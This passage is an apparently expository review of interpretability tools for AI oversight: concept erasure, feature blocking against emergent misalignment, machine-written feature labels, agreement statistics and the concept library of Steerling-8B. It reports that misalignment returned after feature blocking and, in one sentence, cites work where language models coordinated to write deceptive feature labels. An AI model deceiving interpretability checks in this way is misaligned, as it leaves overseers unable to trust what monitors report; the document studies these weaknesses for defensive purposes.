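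He and colleagues prove that when the task and the erased attribute are associated, no edit can block linear prediction of the attribute both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear signal for the diagnosis. LEACE also lowered a linear classifier's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, partly because it made treated patients harder to recognise. A version that erases the tube only within each diagnosis lowered the score only to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable within diagnoses as LEACE did.

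They found the same pattern in photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After every edit, the linear probe performed at chance on the fitting data, but the models' representations kept more than 90% of their original within-group information.

### Related concepts and side effects

An edit can fail by leaving concepts related to the target in place, or by damaging concepts it should have kept. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion for both problems in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They grouped 79 everyday objects under 11 broader classes such as "vehicle", and added sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts. Each edited model produced four images per prompt, and image-recognition models checked what was in them.

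The researchers counted everything below the target in the hierarchy as part of it, so erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars and red cars. As measured with CLIP, the unedited model produced the target concepts 92.7% of the time. After editing, this fell to between 23.1% and 34.4%, depending on the method. The rate for concepts that should have survived also fell, from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%. The method that reduced the target concepts most, to 23.1%, left the other concepts at 57.6%.

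Narrower concepts often survived the removal of a broad one, more than 80% of the time in six categories. Erasure did the most damage to concepts close to the target, so erasing "red car" also affected red buses. Attributes also moved to the wrong object more often after erasure. For example, a model that could no longer draw a blue couch drew a blue potted plant. Erasing narrower concepts one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. Testing only the named target would have missed most of these effects, but the hierarchy is also a list, so related concepts left out of it would go untested.

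Karvonen, Rager and colleagues proposed a similar test for language models. They train a separate classifier for each of several related classes of text, then delete the features most relevant to one class. A good edit lowers accuracy for that class and leaves accuracy for the others unchanged. They acknowledge that their tests depend on concepts people understand and can miss other important features.

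### Three causes of a partial edit

An unwanted behaviour may survive an edit because the concept behind it wasn't listed, because the concept's direction was poorly estimated, or because the model produces the behaviour in another way. The repair depends on the cause, since a missing concept has to be added to the list, while a poorly estimated direction has to be estimated again.

An engineer can separate the first two by sorting the remaining cases with independent labels for the listed concepts. In the earlier example of two cues, the behaviour persisted only in prompts without the listed cue, which pointed to an omission from the list. If it had persisted in prompts with the listed cue, a poorly estimated direction would have been more likely. The engineer can then change one thing at a time. The list was the problem if adding a concept removes the remaining behaviour, and the estimate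 was the problem if recalculating the direction of the same listed concept removes it.

He and colleagues ran a test of this kind. An edit calculated on one set of images may fit another badly, so they ruled out this source of error by recalculating the edit on the representations to be shared. After LEACE, a linear classifier still detected the tube slightly better than chance within each diagnosis, at 0.564 and 0.530. After the version that works within diagnoses, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483. The signal that remained after LEACE therefore came from the choice of what to erase.

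The two causes can be hard to tell apart when one name covers several directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work from 2025 that found multiple independent directions behind a model's refusals. An edit along one of them would be incomplete even if "refusal" was on the list and that direction was accurate. Gonen and Goldberg's result has the same ambiguity. The ten word pairs may have given a poor estimate of gender, or the stereotypes linking "nurse" to "receptionist" may count as separate concepts that nobody listed. Compensation can't explain the result for the 2016 method, because nobody trained the embeddings after editing them.

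Compensation shows up most clearly over time. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice while trying to prevent emergent misalignment. They compared the original model with a misaligned copy to find autoencoder features whose activity had changed. They then chose the best 20 of those that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. During new training runs, they penalised the model whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction.

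Without the penalty, 40% of answers to separate test prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained models on bad advice in other fields and on insecure code. Across six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherent answers. But when training continued beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

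Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why misalignment returned despite the block. The features might have changed their meaning during training, later layers might have learned to work around the block, or the model might have started using other directions at or before the blocked layer. The autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activity well, which is some evidence against the first explanation but doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning. To test the second, they froze every layer after the blocked one. Misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers weren't necessary for it.

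They then ran the original model alongside the one in which misalignment had returned, and copied the original's activity at the blocked layer into the misaligned model as it generated answers. The misalignment disappeared, without any increase in incoherent answers or refusals. The harmful signal must therefore have been present by that layer. Another search at that layer found new features that could influence the behaviour.

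These features were missing from the list of 20, but they probably mattered little until further training made use of them, because blocking the 20 had nearly eliminated the behaviour after one pass. An auditor checking the list immediately after the edit could have correctly judged it adequate at that point. Chen and colleagues met a similar problem when they penalised changes along a persona vector during training, and the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

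By saving copies of a model during training, researchers can tell whether a behaviour never went away or came back. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer training with both the old and the new features blocked, misalignment stayed consistently lower. However, they had found the new features by studying a model in which misalignment had already returned.

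## Whether machine-written labels are right, and what agreement proves

Several of the edits above depended on judging correctly what a feature represents. Language models now write most of the descriptions people use to make that judgment, and they usually test the descriptions too.

### How models write and score labels

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a labeling procedure that several later projects borrowed. They run the inspected model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each autoencoder feature is active. For each feature, they give the explainer (the model that writes the label) 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed. The explainer then writes a description such as "a pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue".

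A feature can get a label only if the sample text activates it. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never activated on the sample. When the researchers used text closer to the autoencoder's training data, that share fell to 1%. Some features therefore seem inactive only because of the text someone chose.

Next, a scorer tests the label on further passages. Bills and colleagues introduced the original test, simulation. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, because any one feature is inactive on almost all text. They asked people to rate 81 labels against 700 passages and checked how well each test's scores matched the ratings.

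| Test | What happens | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the activating tokens | 0.69 |
| Simulation | The scorer predicts the feature's strength on each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | The scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the feature | 0.59 |
| Embedding | A small text encoder measures whether activating passages are closer in meaning to the label than other passages are | 0.32 |

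The tests have different weaknesses, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one. A label that names the right word but omits the necessary context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection penalizes a label less if it describes the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it.

All four tests concern what activates a feature, but an engineer planning an edit needs to know how the feature affects the model's output. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activated it shared no simple pattern. Features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. An auditor who discards every feature with a low score may therefore lose some of the most useful ones for steering.

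### High scores for labels that are too broad

The examples an explainer sees affect how broad its label is. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations writes a concise label that often fails on weaker ones. If it sees examples from the whole range, the label can become too broad to mean much. The strongest examples can also be unrepresentative. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for pale staining in tissue images that may activate most strongly on empty slides.

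In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain how a label that is too broad can get a perfect score. Their example is a feature that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the text, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the label, and the scorer will have no passage that reveals the mistake.

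The same thing can happen when the text contains other Toms. Suppose "Tom" appears in 1,000 of a million passages, and the feature activates only on the 100 that say "Hello Tom". The explainer labels the feature "the name Tom". A typical test mixes activating passages with random non-activating ones. The scorer correctly identifies all the activating passages. A random sample of 100 non-activating passages has less than a one in ten chance of including a Tom, so the label will usually get a perfect score, although it is wrong about 900 of the 1,000 passages it describes.

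Dugan and colleagues tested machine-written labels while building a readable detector of AI-written text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a label for each feature from ten documents, then used the label to predict how strongly the feature would activate on 50 documents. For their main comparison, they kept only features whose predicted and actual activations had a correlation above 0.7. For a subset of features, they also had language models turn each label into a search pattern, and compared the pattern's matches with the feature's activity. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

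They describe this check as informal. A badly written search pattern would make a good label look bad. Search patterns also suit labels about particular words and punctuation, such as "the word 'thorough'", so the result may not hold for more abstract concepts.

A label that is too broad can hide a gap in a vocabulary. Someone who reads "the name Tom" on a list will assume that a monitor covers every Tom, when it covers Tom only in greetings such as "Hello Tom". Testing the label on near misses such as "Goodbye Tom" would expose the error, and Dugan and colleagues suggest looking for better examples of these. But if a language model writes the label without accounting for "Hello", it may also fail to include such near misses when it writes the test.

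Their labels did carry information about the detector. The researchers gave Gemini one label at a time and asked it to rewrite a document to remove only that feature. They compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated contribution. Across versions of the detector, the rank correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews and from 0.36 to 0.62 for a wider mix of texts.

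Dugan and colleagues also gave Gemini the whole list of features active in an AI-written document and asked it to remove them, repeating this three times. The detector then classified 60% to 100% of the documents as human, depending on the version, compared with at most 8.7% when Gemini was told only to make the text sound more human. The researchers take this as a sign that their lists are fairly complete. However, their detector can only use features from the autoencoders, so the result provides little evidence about what else the original neural detector relied on.

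### Checking labels against known answers

Researchers sometimes judge machine-written labels against other machine-written labels. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B directly from the features' directions. As the correct answers, they used labels that language models had written for Neuronpedia, a public database. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each new description matched the one in the database.

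The researchers then examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible score. They traced 43.5% of the apparent errors to poor labels in the database and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Another 18% involved features that were active too rarely to characterise. About 27% were clear errors by the newly trained model. In one case, the database described a feature as responding to technical terms about computation, but the new model correctly described it as responding to phrases that draw a contrast, such as "rather than".

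Li and colleagues looked only at apparent failures, so the 43.5% is not the share of bad labels in the whole database. Their analysis also can't show how often a model learned to repeat a wrong label and was marked correct.

In part of their work, Meissen and colleagues had a more dependable standard, because they used computer-generated faces with recorded attributes such as glasses and hats. They trained a probe for each attribute and had GPT-4.1 label the probe's direction without telling it the attribute's name. On a version of the detection test for images, the machine-written labels scored 85.2% and the true names 88.2%. The true names fell short of 100% because the probes' directions don't match the attributes perfectly.

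For features that an autoencoder found by itself, the best settings scored an average of only about 67% to 71%, against 50% for chance, on faces, tissue samples and satellite images. Nobody knows the correct labels for these features, so a low score could mean either a poor label or a feature with no clear meaning.

The same question arises when a model labels examples. Debole and colleagues gave three vision-language models the existing concept vocabularies of three image collections and compared the models' labels with the reference annotations. The vocabularies were complete, so the comparison isolates labelling errors. In the table, the first figure is precision, which falls when a model labels concepts that aren't there, and the second is recall, which falls when it misses concepts that are. Both are percentages averaged across concepts.

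| Labeller | Coloured 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA, a language model that reads images | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

Each collection had a different best labeller. Grounding DINO did well on birds but badly on the shapes, so testing it only on birds would have given false confidence in its labels for the shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly on the shapes because they had seen few synthetic images in training. They chose fairly small models, and expect that larger ones might do better.

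They also built classifiers from the labels. On the celebrity photographs, the four classifiers with machine labels scored between 0.95 and 0.99 at predicting gender, compared with 0.95 for one trained on the reference annotations. For concept accuracy, they scored only 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the reference classifier. Guessing should score 0.5 on the measure that the paper names, and some of these scores are lower, so they are more useful as comparisons than as absolute values. The gender scores alone would not have shown that the concepts were poor.

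### Accurate labels for unreliable features

Even an accurate label doesn't help much if the feature is a poor unit. Chanin and colleagues identified feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but stays inactive on arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature from Gemma 2 9B that activates on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature activates only on "state".

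Suppose an engineer wants to remove a model's response to all words beginning with "sta" and sets the first feature to zero. The model still responds to "state". If few of the test passages contain "state", the first feature's label will score well, and the second feature's label is correct, so the problem can be seen only by comparing the two features. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore look for pairs of features with similar directions and read the passages that activate them side by side.

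Some features also appear in only one training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders several times on the same models. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. A single direction accounts for most of the variation in these models' activations, and the autoencoder reconstructs it from a different set of features in each run. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, at least 73% of the top 50 features recurred across runs in every affected model. Without that step, even careful labels for the top features would mostly describe a single run of the autoencoder.

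### Kappa and alpha

Researchers who have no correct answers often measure how far labellers agree. Raw agreement flatters labellers when a concept is rare, because two people who say "no" to nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own overall rate of "yes" answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

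Suppose two labellers read 1,000 passages and decide whether each contains a certain concept.

| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: yes | 40 | 30 |
| First labeller: no | 30 | 900 |

The two labelers agree on 940 of 1,000 passages, or 94%. Each says "yes" to 7% of passages, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, which is much less impressive than 94%.

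Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement expected by chance. In the example these are 0.06 and about 0.13, so alpha is also about 0.54. Alpha works with any number of labellers, even if some skipped items. On a rating scale, it can also treat a difference of one point as less serious than a difference of four.

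Suppose that 50 of the 900 passages both labellers rejected do contain the concept. Kappa and alpha stay the same, because both depend only on the labellers' answers. If every "yes" was correct, there are 150 true cases. Each labeller found 70 of them, and together they found 100.

If the labellers made their mistakes independently, we could use their answers to roughly estimate how many cases both missed. The second labeller found 40 of the first one's 70 cases, or 57%. If the second labeller also found 57% of all cases, then the 70 cases it found imply a total of about 122. Together the labellers found 100, so about 22 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. Here both labellers actually missed 50 cases, more than twice the estimate, because they tended to miss the same ones.

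### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

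Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Part of the overlap probably arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as they would be to people. Whatever the cause, shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that a label is right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which one.

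Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers also describe a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, who measured how similar two models are using the probabilities they give to each option, while accounting for the models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

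Neither study tested feature labels, but they probably have the same problem. If an explainer wrongly labels a feature "the name Tom" and the scorer misreads the evidence in the same way, the label passes. Using a scorer from another company reduces this risk less than one might expect, particularly if both models are among the best available. Kim, Lee and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which language models coordinated to write deceptive feature labels, so shared errors may not always be accidental.

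### When a model may replace human annotators

In 2025, Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test for deciding whether a model may replace human labellers. At least three people and the model label the same sample of items. For each person in turn, the researchers work out, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the other people.

Let ρ<sub>m</sub> be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person set aside, and ρ<sub>h</sub> the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model wins the comparison if a statistical test supports

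ρ<sub>m</sub> > ρ<sub>h</sub> − ε

where ε is a margin that allows for the model being cheaper and faster. If the model does at least as well on 85% of items and the person on 90%, the model can win with a margin of 0.1, provided the sample is large enough to rule out luck. The model passes the whole test if it wins against at least half the people.

This test is a stricter basis for replacing people than a high kappa between two models, because it ties the decision to human judgement and a stated margin. But it still measures only agreement, so a model can pass even if it and all the people miss the same 50 cases. The standard also depends on the people, so a model can pass more easily on a concept they find confusing.

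Few developers could afford to have people label a separate sample for each concept in a vocabulary of thousands. Most would probably test a mixture of concepts instead, and a good average can hide errors on the one concept that matters, as it did with the two equally accurate correctors who differed on knees.

### Three explainers and three experts

Kim, Lee and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive tool for finding out why a feature label fails, in an attempt to bring people back into checking labels. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each write one label for every feature. Each label gets a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score, so every feature has nine scores.

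To measure how far the explainers agree, the tool splits their labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, which its phrases share equally. The consensus score is

S = (1/N) Σ<sub>k</sub> W<sub>k</sub> (E<sub>k</sub> − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of explainers, W<sub>k</sub> is the total weight of the phrases in group k, and E<sub>k</sub> is the number of explainers who contributed to it. Suppose each of the three writes two phrases, and all three mention sport but agree on nothing else. The sport group has a weight of 1.5, so the score is 1.5/3, or 0.5. If only two mention sport, the score drops to about 0.17.

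If all three explainers write "the name Tom", the score is 1, even if the feature also requires "Hello" to activate. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases, and add the other tests as a separate check. But Llama writes one of the labels and also scores the fuzzing and detection tests, so the check is only partly separate.

For the case study, three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours sorting 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B into five diagnoses. Each gave a final diagnosis to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on those decisions sorted the rest.

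| Diagnosis | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | The labels match what activates the feature | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
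| Noisy activation | The activating passages have no clear pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

Judging by the experts' totals, about half the features have good labels, and most of the others have no clear meaning to label. If so, better prompts for the explainers would fix only a small part of the problem, and fixing the rest would require retraining the autoencoder.

These totals are less reliable than they look because the classifier produced nearly all of them. To check the diagnoses, Kim, Lee and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect and all five diagnoses count equally, the experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's extensions of them scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The tool had selected most of these features as hard cases, so the classifier may do better on ordinary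 ones. The reference labels are also open to question, because one of the paper's authors settled each one after consulting Claude Opus 4.8's reasons.

When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed thresholds on automatic scores, this method classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well-explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy. The experts correctly identified between 67% and 87%. An auditor who kept every feature that passed the thresholds would therefore have kept many that had no clear meaning.

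Combining all three experts raised the overall score to 0.62, from about 0.4 for each expert's full session. Most of the improvement came from diagnosing more features by hand, which added a net 158 correct diagnoses across the three sessions. Majority voting on features that several experts had examined added only nine. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and the experts disagreed mostly about how strict to be before calling a feature well explained.

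Agreement among the models also influenced one of the three experts checking them. Two experts read the activating passages first and formed their own idea of the pattern. The third started with the phrases the models' explanations shared, and later reversed three decisions. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend showing people the evidence before the consensus.

### Consistency, truth and gaps

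Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement, because two labellers who give different answers to a clear yes-or-no question can't both be right, while two who agree may both be wrong. An auditor can also use disagreements to find the passages to examine. High kappa or alpha shows only that labellers apply a listed concept consistently. A monitor needs that consistency because its results would otherwise depend on who did the labelling.

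To find the mistakes both labellers make, someone has to check passages on which they agree, using better evidence than the labellers had. In the example, 50 of the 900 passages that both labellers rejected contain the concept. A careful reader who checked a random 55 of those 900 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. Checking only the 60 disagreements, where reviewers usually spend their time, would find none of the 50.

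A reader who checks the labels can correct them for a concept on the list. If the concept isn't on the list, nobody has labelled any passages for it, so there is no agreement to measure.

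## A language model trained on 33,732 concepts, most of them machine-made

Researchers in the studies so far either applied a concept vocabulary to a finished model or built a fairly small classifier around one. Guide Labs trained a whole language model with a concept vocabulary. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learned 33,732 named concepts while learning to fill in hidden words in text. Another model supplied nearly all of those concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes both Steerling-8B and Atlas, the system that produced the list. The paper is a case report by the developers themselves. They used the same list for every model they trained with concepts, so their results can't show what a different list would have changed.

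### The case for choosing concepts first

Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, so nothing makes its internal variables match people's ideas. Anyone who inspects the model afterwards is looking for a structure that training did not reward. They cite the weaknesses of probes and autoencoders described earlier, as well as work from 2026 in which random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some tests of probing and editing.

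Two models can also predict equally well while working differently inside, so even a perfect explanation of one may not apply to the other. If developers fix the concepts before training, every run has the same named variables, which would help an auditor compare successive versions of a model. But the versions would also share the list's omissions, so comparing them wouldn't reveal which concepts are missing.

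The researchers considered existing lists before making their own. They rejected PaCE's dictionary because single words can't express higher-level ideas, and autoencoder features because they may not mean anything to people. Other lists covered only narrow tasks, such as judging sentiment.

They set five conditions for a faithful explanation.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The named variables take part in computing the output |
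| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit to within a stated tolerance |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of edit |
| Interpretation | Each description matches what its variable encodes |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the developers report the rest |

A variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender can meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth, which is the leakage described earlier. A forum discussion of the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, includes the objection that training towards labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The design partly answers this because Steerling adds each concept's contribution directly into its output, but a concept that contributes may still have the wrong name.

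The coverage condition comes closest to addressing omitted concepts, but it concerns how much is left unexplained, not how important that part is. Omitting a rarely active concept would therefore barely affect coverage, even if the concept had very harmful effects.

### From 6.6 million documents to 33,606 concepts

Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, did much of the work of making the list.

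| Step | Result | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sample documents | 6.6 million | The designers, who balanced five categories of text |
| Cut them into passages | 44 million | A sentence splitter and fixed length limits |
| Write tags | About 500 million, of which 14 million were distinct | Mistral, filling in forms that the designers wrote |
| Group similar tags | 80,000 clusters | A text encoder and a clustering algorithm; the designers chose the number |
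| Discard incoherent clusters | About 17,000 removed | Mistral's scores; the designers set the cut-offs |
| Name the rest | About 62,000 names | Mistral |
| Merge near-duplicates | About 33,606 concepts | A second text encoder, a grouping algorithm and a language model that wrote the joint names |

The forms had four to six fields, which varied with the kind of text. For web pages they included topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about a fishing trip in a Pokémon story received tags such as "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". A kind of concept without its own field, such as whether a writer is being deceptive, could only appear under another field.

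Madsen and colleagues chose Mistral mainly because it followed the forms reliably. Models from the Phi family got stuck in repetitive loops, and Qwen2.5-7B often returned the wrong number of fields. With 44 million passages, even a 1% rate of formatting errors would have spoiled about 440,000. Reliable formatting is a sensible engineering reason, but it has little to do with which model would identify the most concepts. The designers asked for many overlapping tags at this stage because "absent concepts cannot be recovered downstream".

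The clustering step grouped tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Mistral then scored samples of ten tags from the centre of each cluster, from its edge and at random from the whole cluster. A cluster passed if its centre sample scored at least 9 out of 10, its edge sample at least 7 and its random sample at least 8. About a fifth of the clusters failed. If they were of average size, removing them discarded roughly 3 million distinct tags.

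Some of those clusters probably joined tags that shared a word but not a meaning. Others may have joined tags with a connection that a specialist would recognise but Mistral missed. The paper reports no human check of what the filter discarded. Mistral wrote the tags, filtered the clusters and named the ones that remained, so one weakness in the model could affect all three steps.

Madsen and colleagues respond to a related worry, that a language model might invent concepts, by pointing out that Mistral named patterns found in tags for real text. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address omissions, because a pattern could enter the clusters only if Mistral had tagged it.

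The researchers then removed nearly half the names by merging concepts. They linked each concept to similar ones among its 20 nearest neighbours, and an algorithm divided the resulting network into groups. They repeated this with looser similarity cut-offs, from 0.95 down to 0.85. Two concepts that aren't very similar can end up in the same group if a third concept links them.

The designers chose the remaining 126 labels in advance, covering about 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 alignment-relevant categories. A language model decided only which of these applied to a passage. People therefore chose less than 0.4% of the vocabulary, although that part includes the labels meant for alignment. A reviewer could read all 126 in a few minutes and argue about what they leave out, but could hardly do the same with the 33,606 machine-made labels.

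Finally, the researchers trained a small classifier on 2.3 million of the tagged passages and used it to label about 11 billion passages for Steerling. The classifier can assign only a limited number of concepts of each kind to a passage, so it can leave a listed concept unlabelled even when the passage contains it.

### Why science takes up 38% of the list

Madsen and colleagues sorted the concepts by the Library of Congress system for classifying books. Science accounts for 38%, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. More than 3,700 concepts fall under mathematical analysis, geometry and algebra. The researchers say this distribution reflects the training text rather than an editorial choice.

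Their own figures cast doubt on that explanation. They drew the concepts from a sample balanced across web text, academic writing, mathematics, code and question-answer exchanges. But web pages and machine-written rewordings of them made up about 84% of the 1.24 trillion tokens in Steerling's main training text, and the two dedicated mathematics collections made up about 2%. They chose to balance the sample, which gave mathematics far more weight than it had in training.

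The clustering method probably added to the skew, because it counted each distinct tag once, whether Mistral had used it twice or a million times. A field with many technical terms therefore supplies more points to cluster than a field that people discuss at length in ordinary words. So an overseer gets fine distinctions within geometry but may get much coarser ones for everyday dealings between people.

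### What the checks measured

Mistral also evaluated most of the results by rating, from 1 to 5, how clearly each tag or concept was present in its passage.

| What Mistral scored | Pairs of passage and label | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 |
| Concepts derived from those tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 |
| Concepts assigned by the classifier | 4.93 million | 2.94 |

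The researchers count a score of 2 or more as a success, and about 98% of the tags and derived concepts reached it, though Mistral's instructions define a 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related". The classifier's labels, which Steerling learned from, scored lowest. People who rated small samples of the tags and derived concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral's scores may be slightly too low.

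Madsen and colleagues recognised that a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster and then approve of it. They therefore ran a human study in two phases. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Here P(w | c) is how often the word *w* appears in passages labelled with concept *c*, and P(w) is how often it appears in all passages. A word ten times as common under a concept as overall has a lift of 10. The researchers took ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten more from the remaining areas.

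In the first phase, nine people saw only these words. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of 303 responses, 55% were rated 4 or 5, 27% were rated 3, and 17% were rated 1 or 2. Mistral's strict filter had already removed the clusters it classed as incoherent, so the low ratings suggest it missed some. However, Mistral had judged tags rather than the separate words that people saw.

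In the second phase, eight people rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 and the human ones 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't approving every plausible name. A machine-written name outscored a human one with a probability of 0.62.

This is good evidence that the names are understandable, although the comparison was not quite equal because Mistral had 50 to 100 tags per cluster and the people had only the word lists. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study tests the naming method rather than every concept, and that raters compared names with words instead of full passages. The 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the list.

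The paper does not measure missed concepts. Breadth is one of the researchers' requirements for a good library, but every check starts from a tag or concept that the pipeline had already produced. They could have asked readers which important ideas in a passage had no label, or written down beforehand the questions an overseer needs answered, which ontology engineers call competency questions.

The sorting by subject comes closest to a search for gaps. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of the 6,517 categories in the library system, including all 20 main classes. The empty categories would be an easy place to start, though an empty category isn't necessarily a gap, since its subject may be filed under a broader heading. The researchers used the categories to describe the list and to choose concepts for the human study.

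### Known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual

Madsen and colleagues did not expect the list to be complete, and they designed Steerling accordingly. Just before the model chooses a word, it divides its internal activity *h* into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of directions for the 33,732 known concepts. The second, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The third, ε, is what remains. The researchers call only ε the residual, but someone working from the supplied list should also count the unknown concepts as unexplained until somebody names them.

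The final step is linear, so a word's score is exactly the sum of what the three parts contribute to it. Madsen and colleagues summarise the split as

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to the score. The average was 0.851 after the main training, 0.876 after a further stage and 0.893 after training to follow instructions. The residual's share therefore fell from about 15% to 11%. The paper doesn't report separate shares for the known and unknown concepts, so it is unclear how much of the output the supplied list explains.

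Three invented cases show how much this can hide.

| Known | Unknown | Residual | Word's total score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 5 | −4 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |

In the second case, the supplied list accounts for only a tenth of the score. In the third, the two concept parts mostly cancel out, and the residual provides half of the remaining score.

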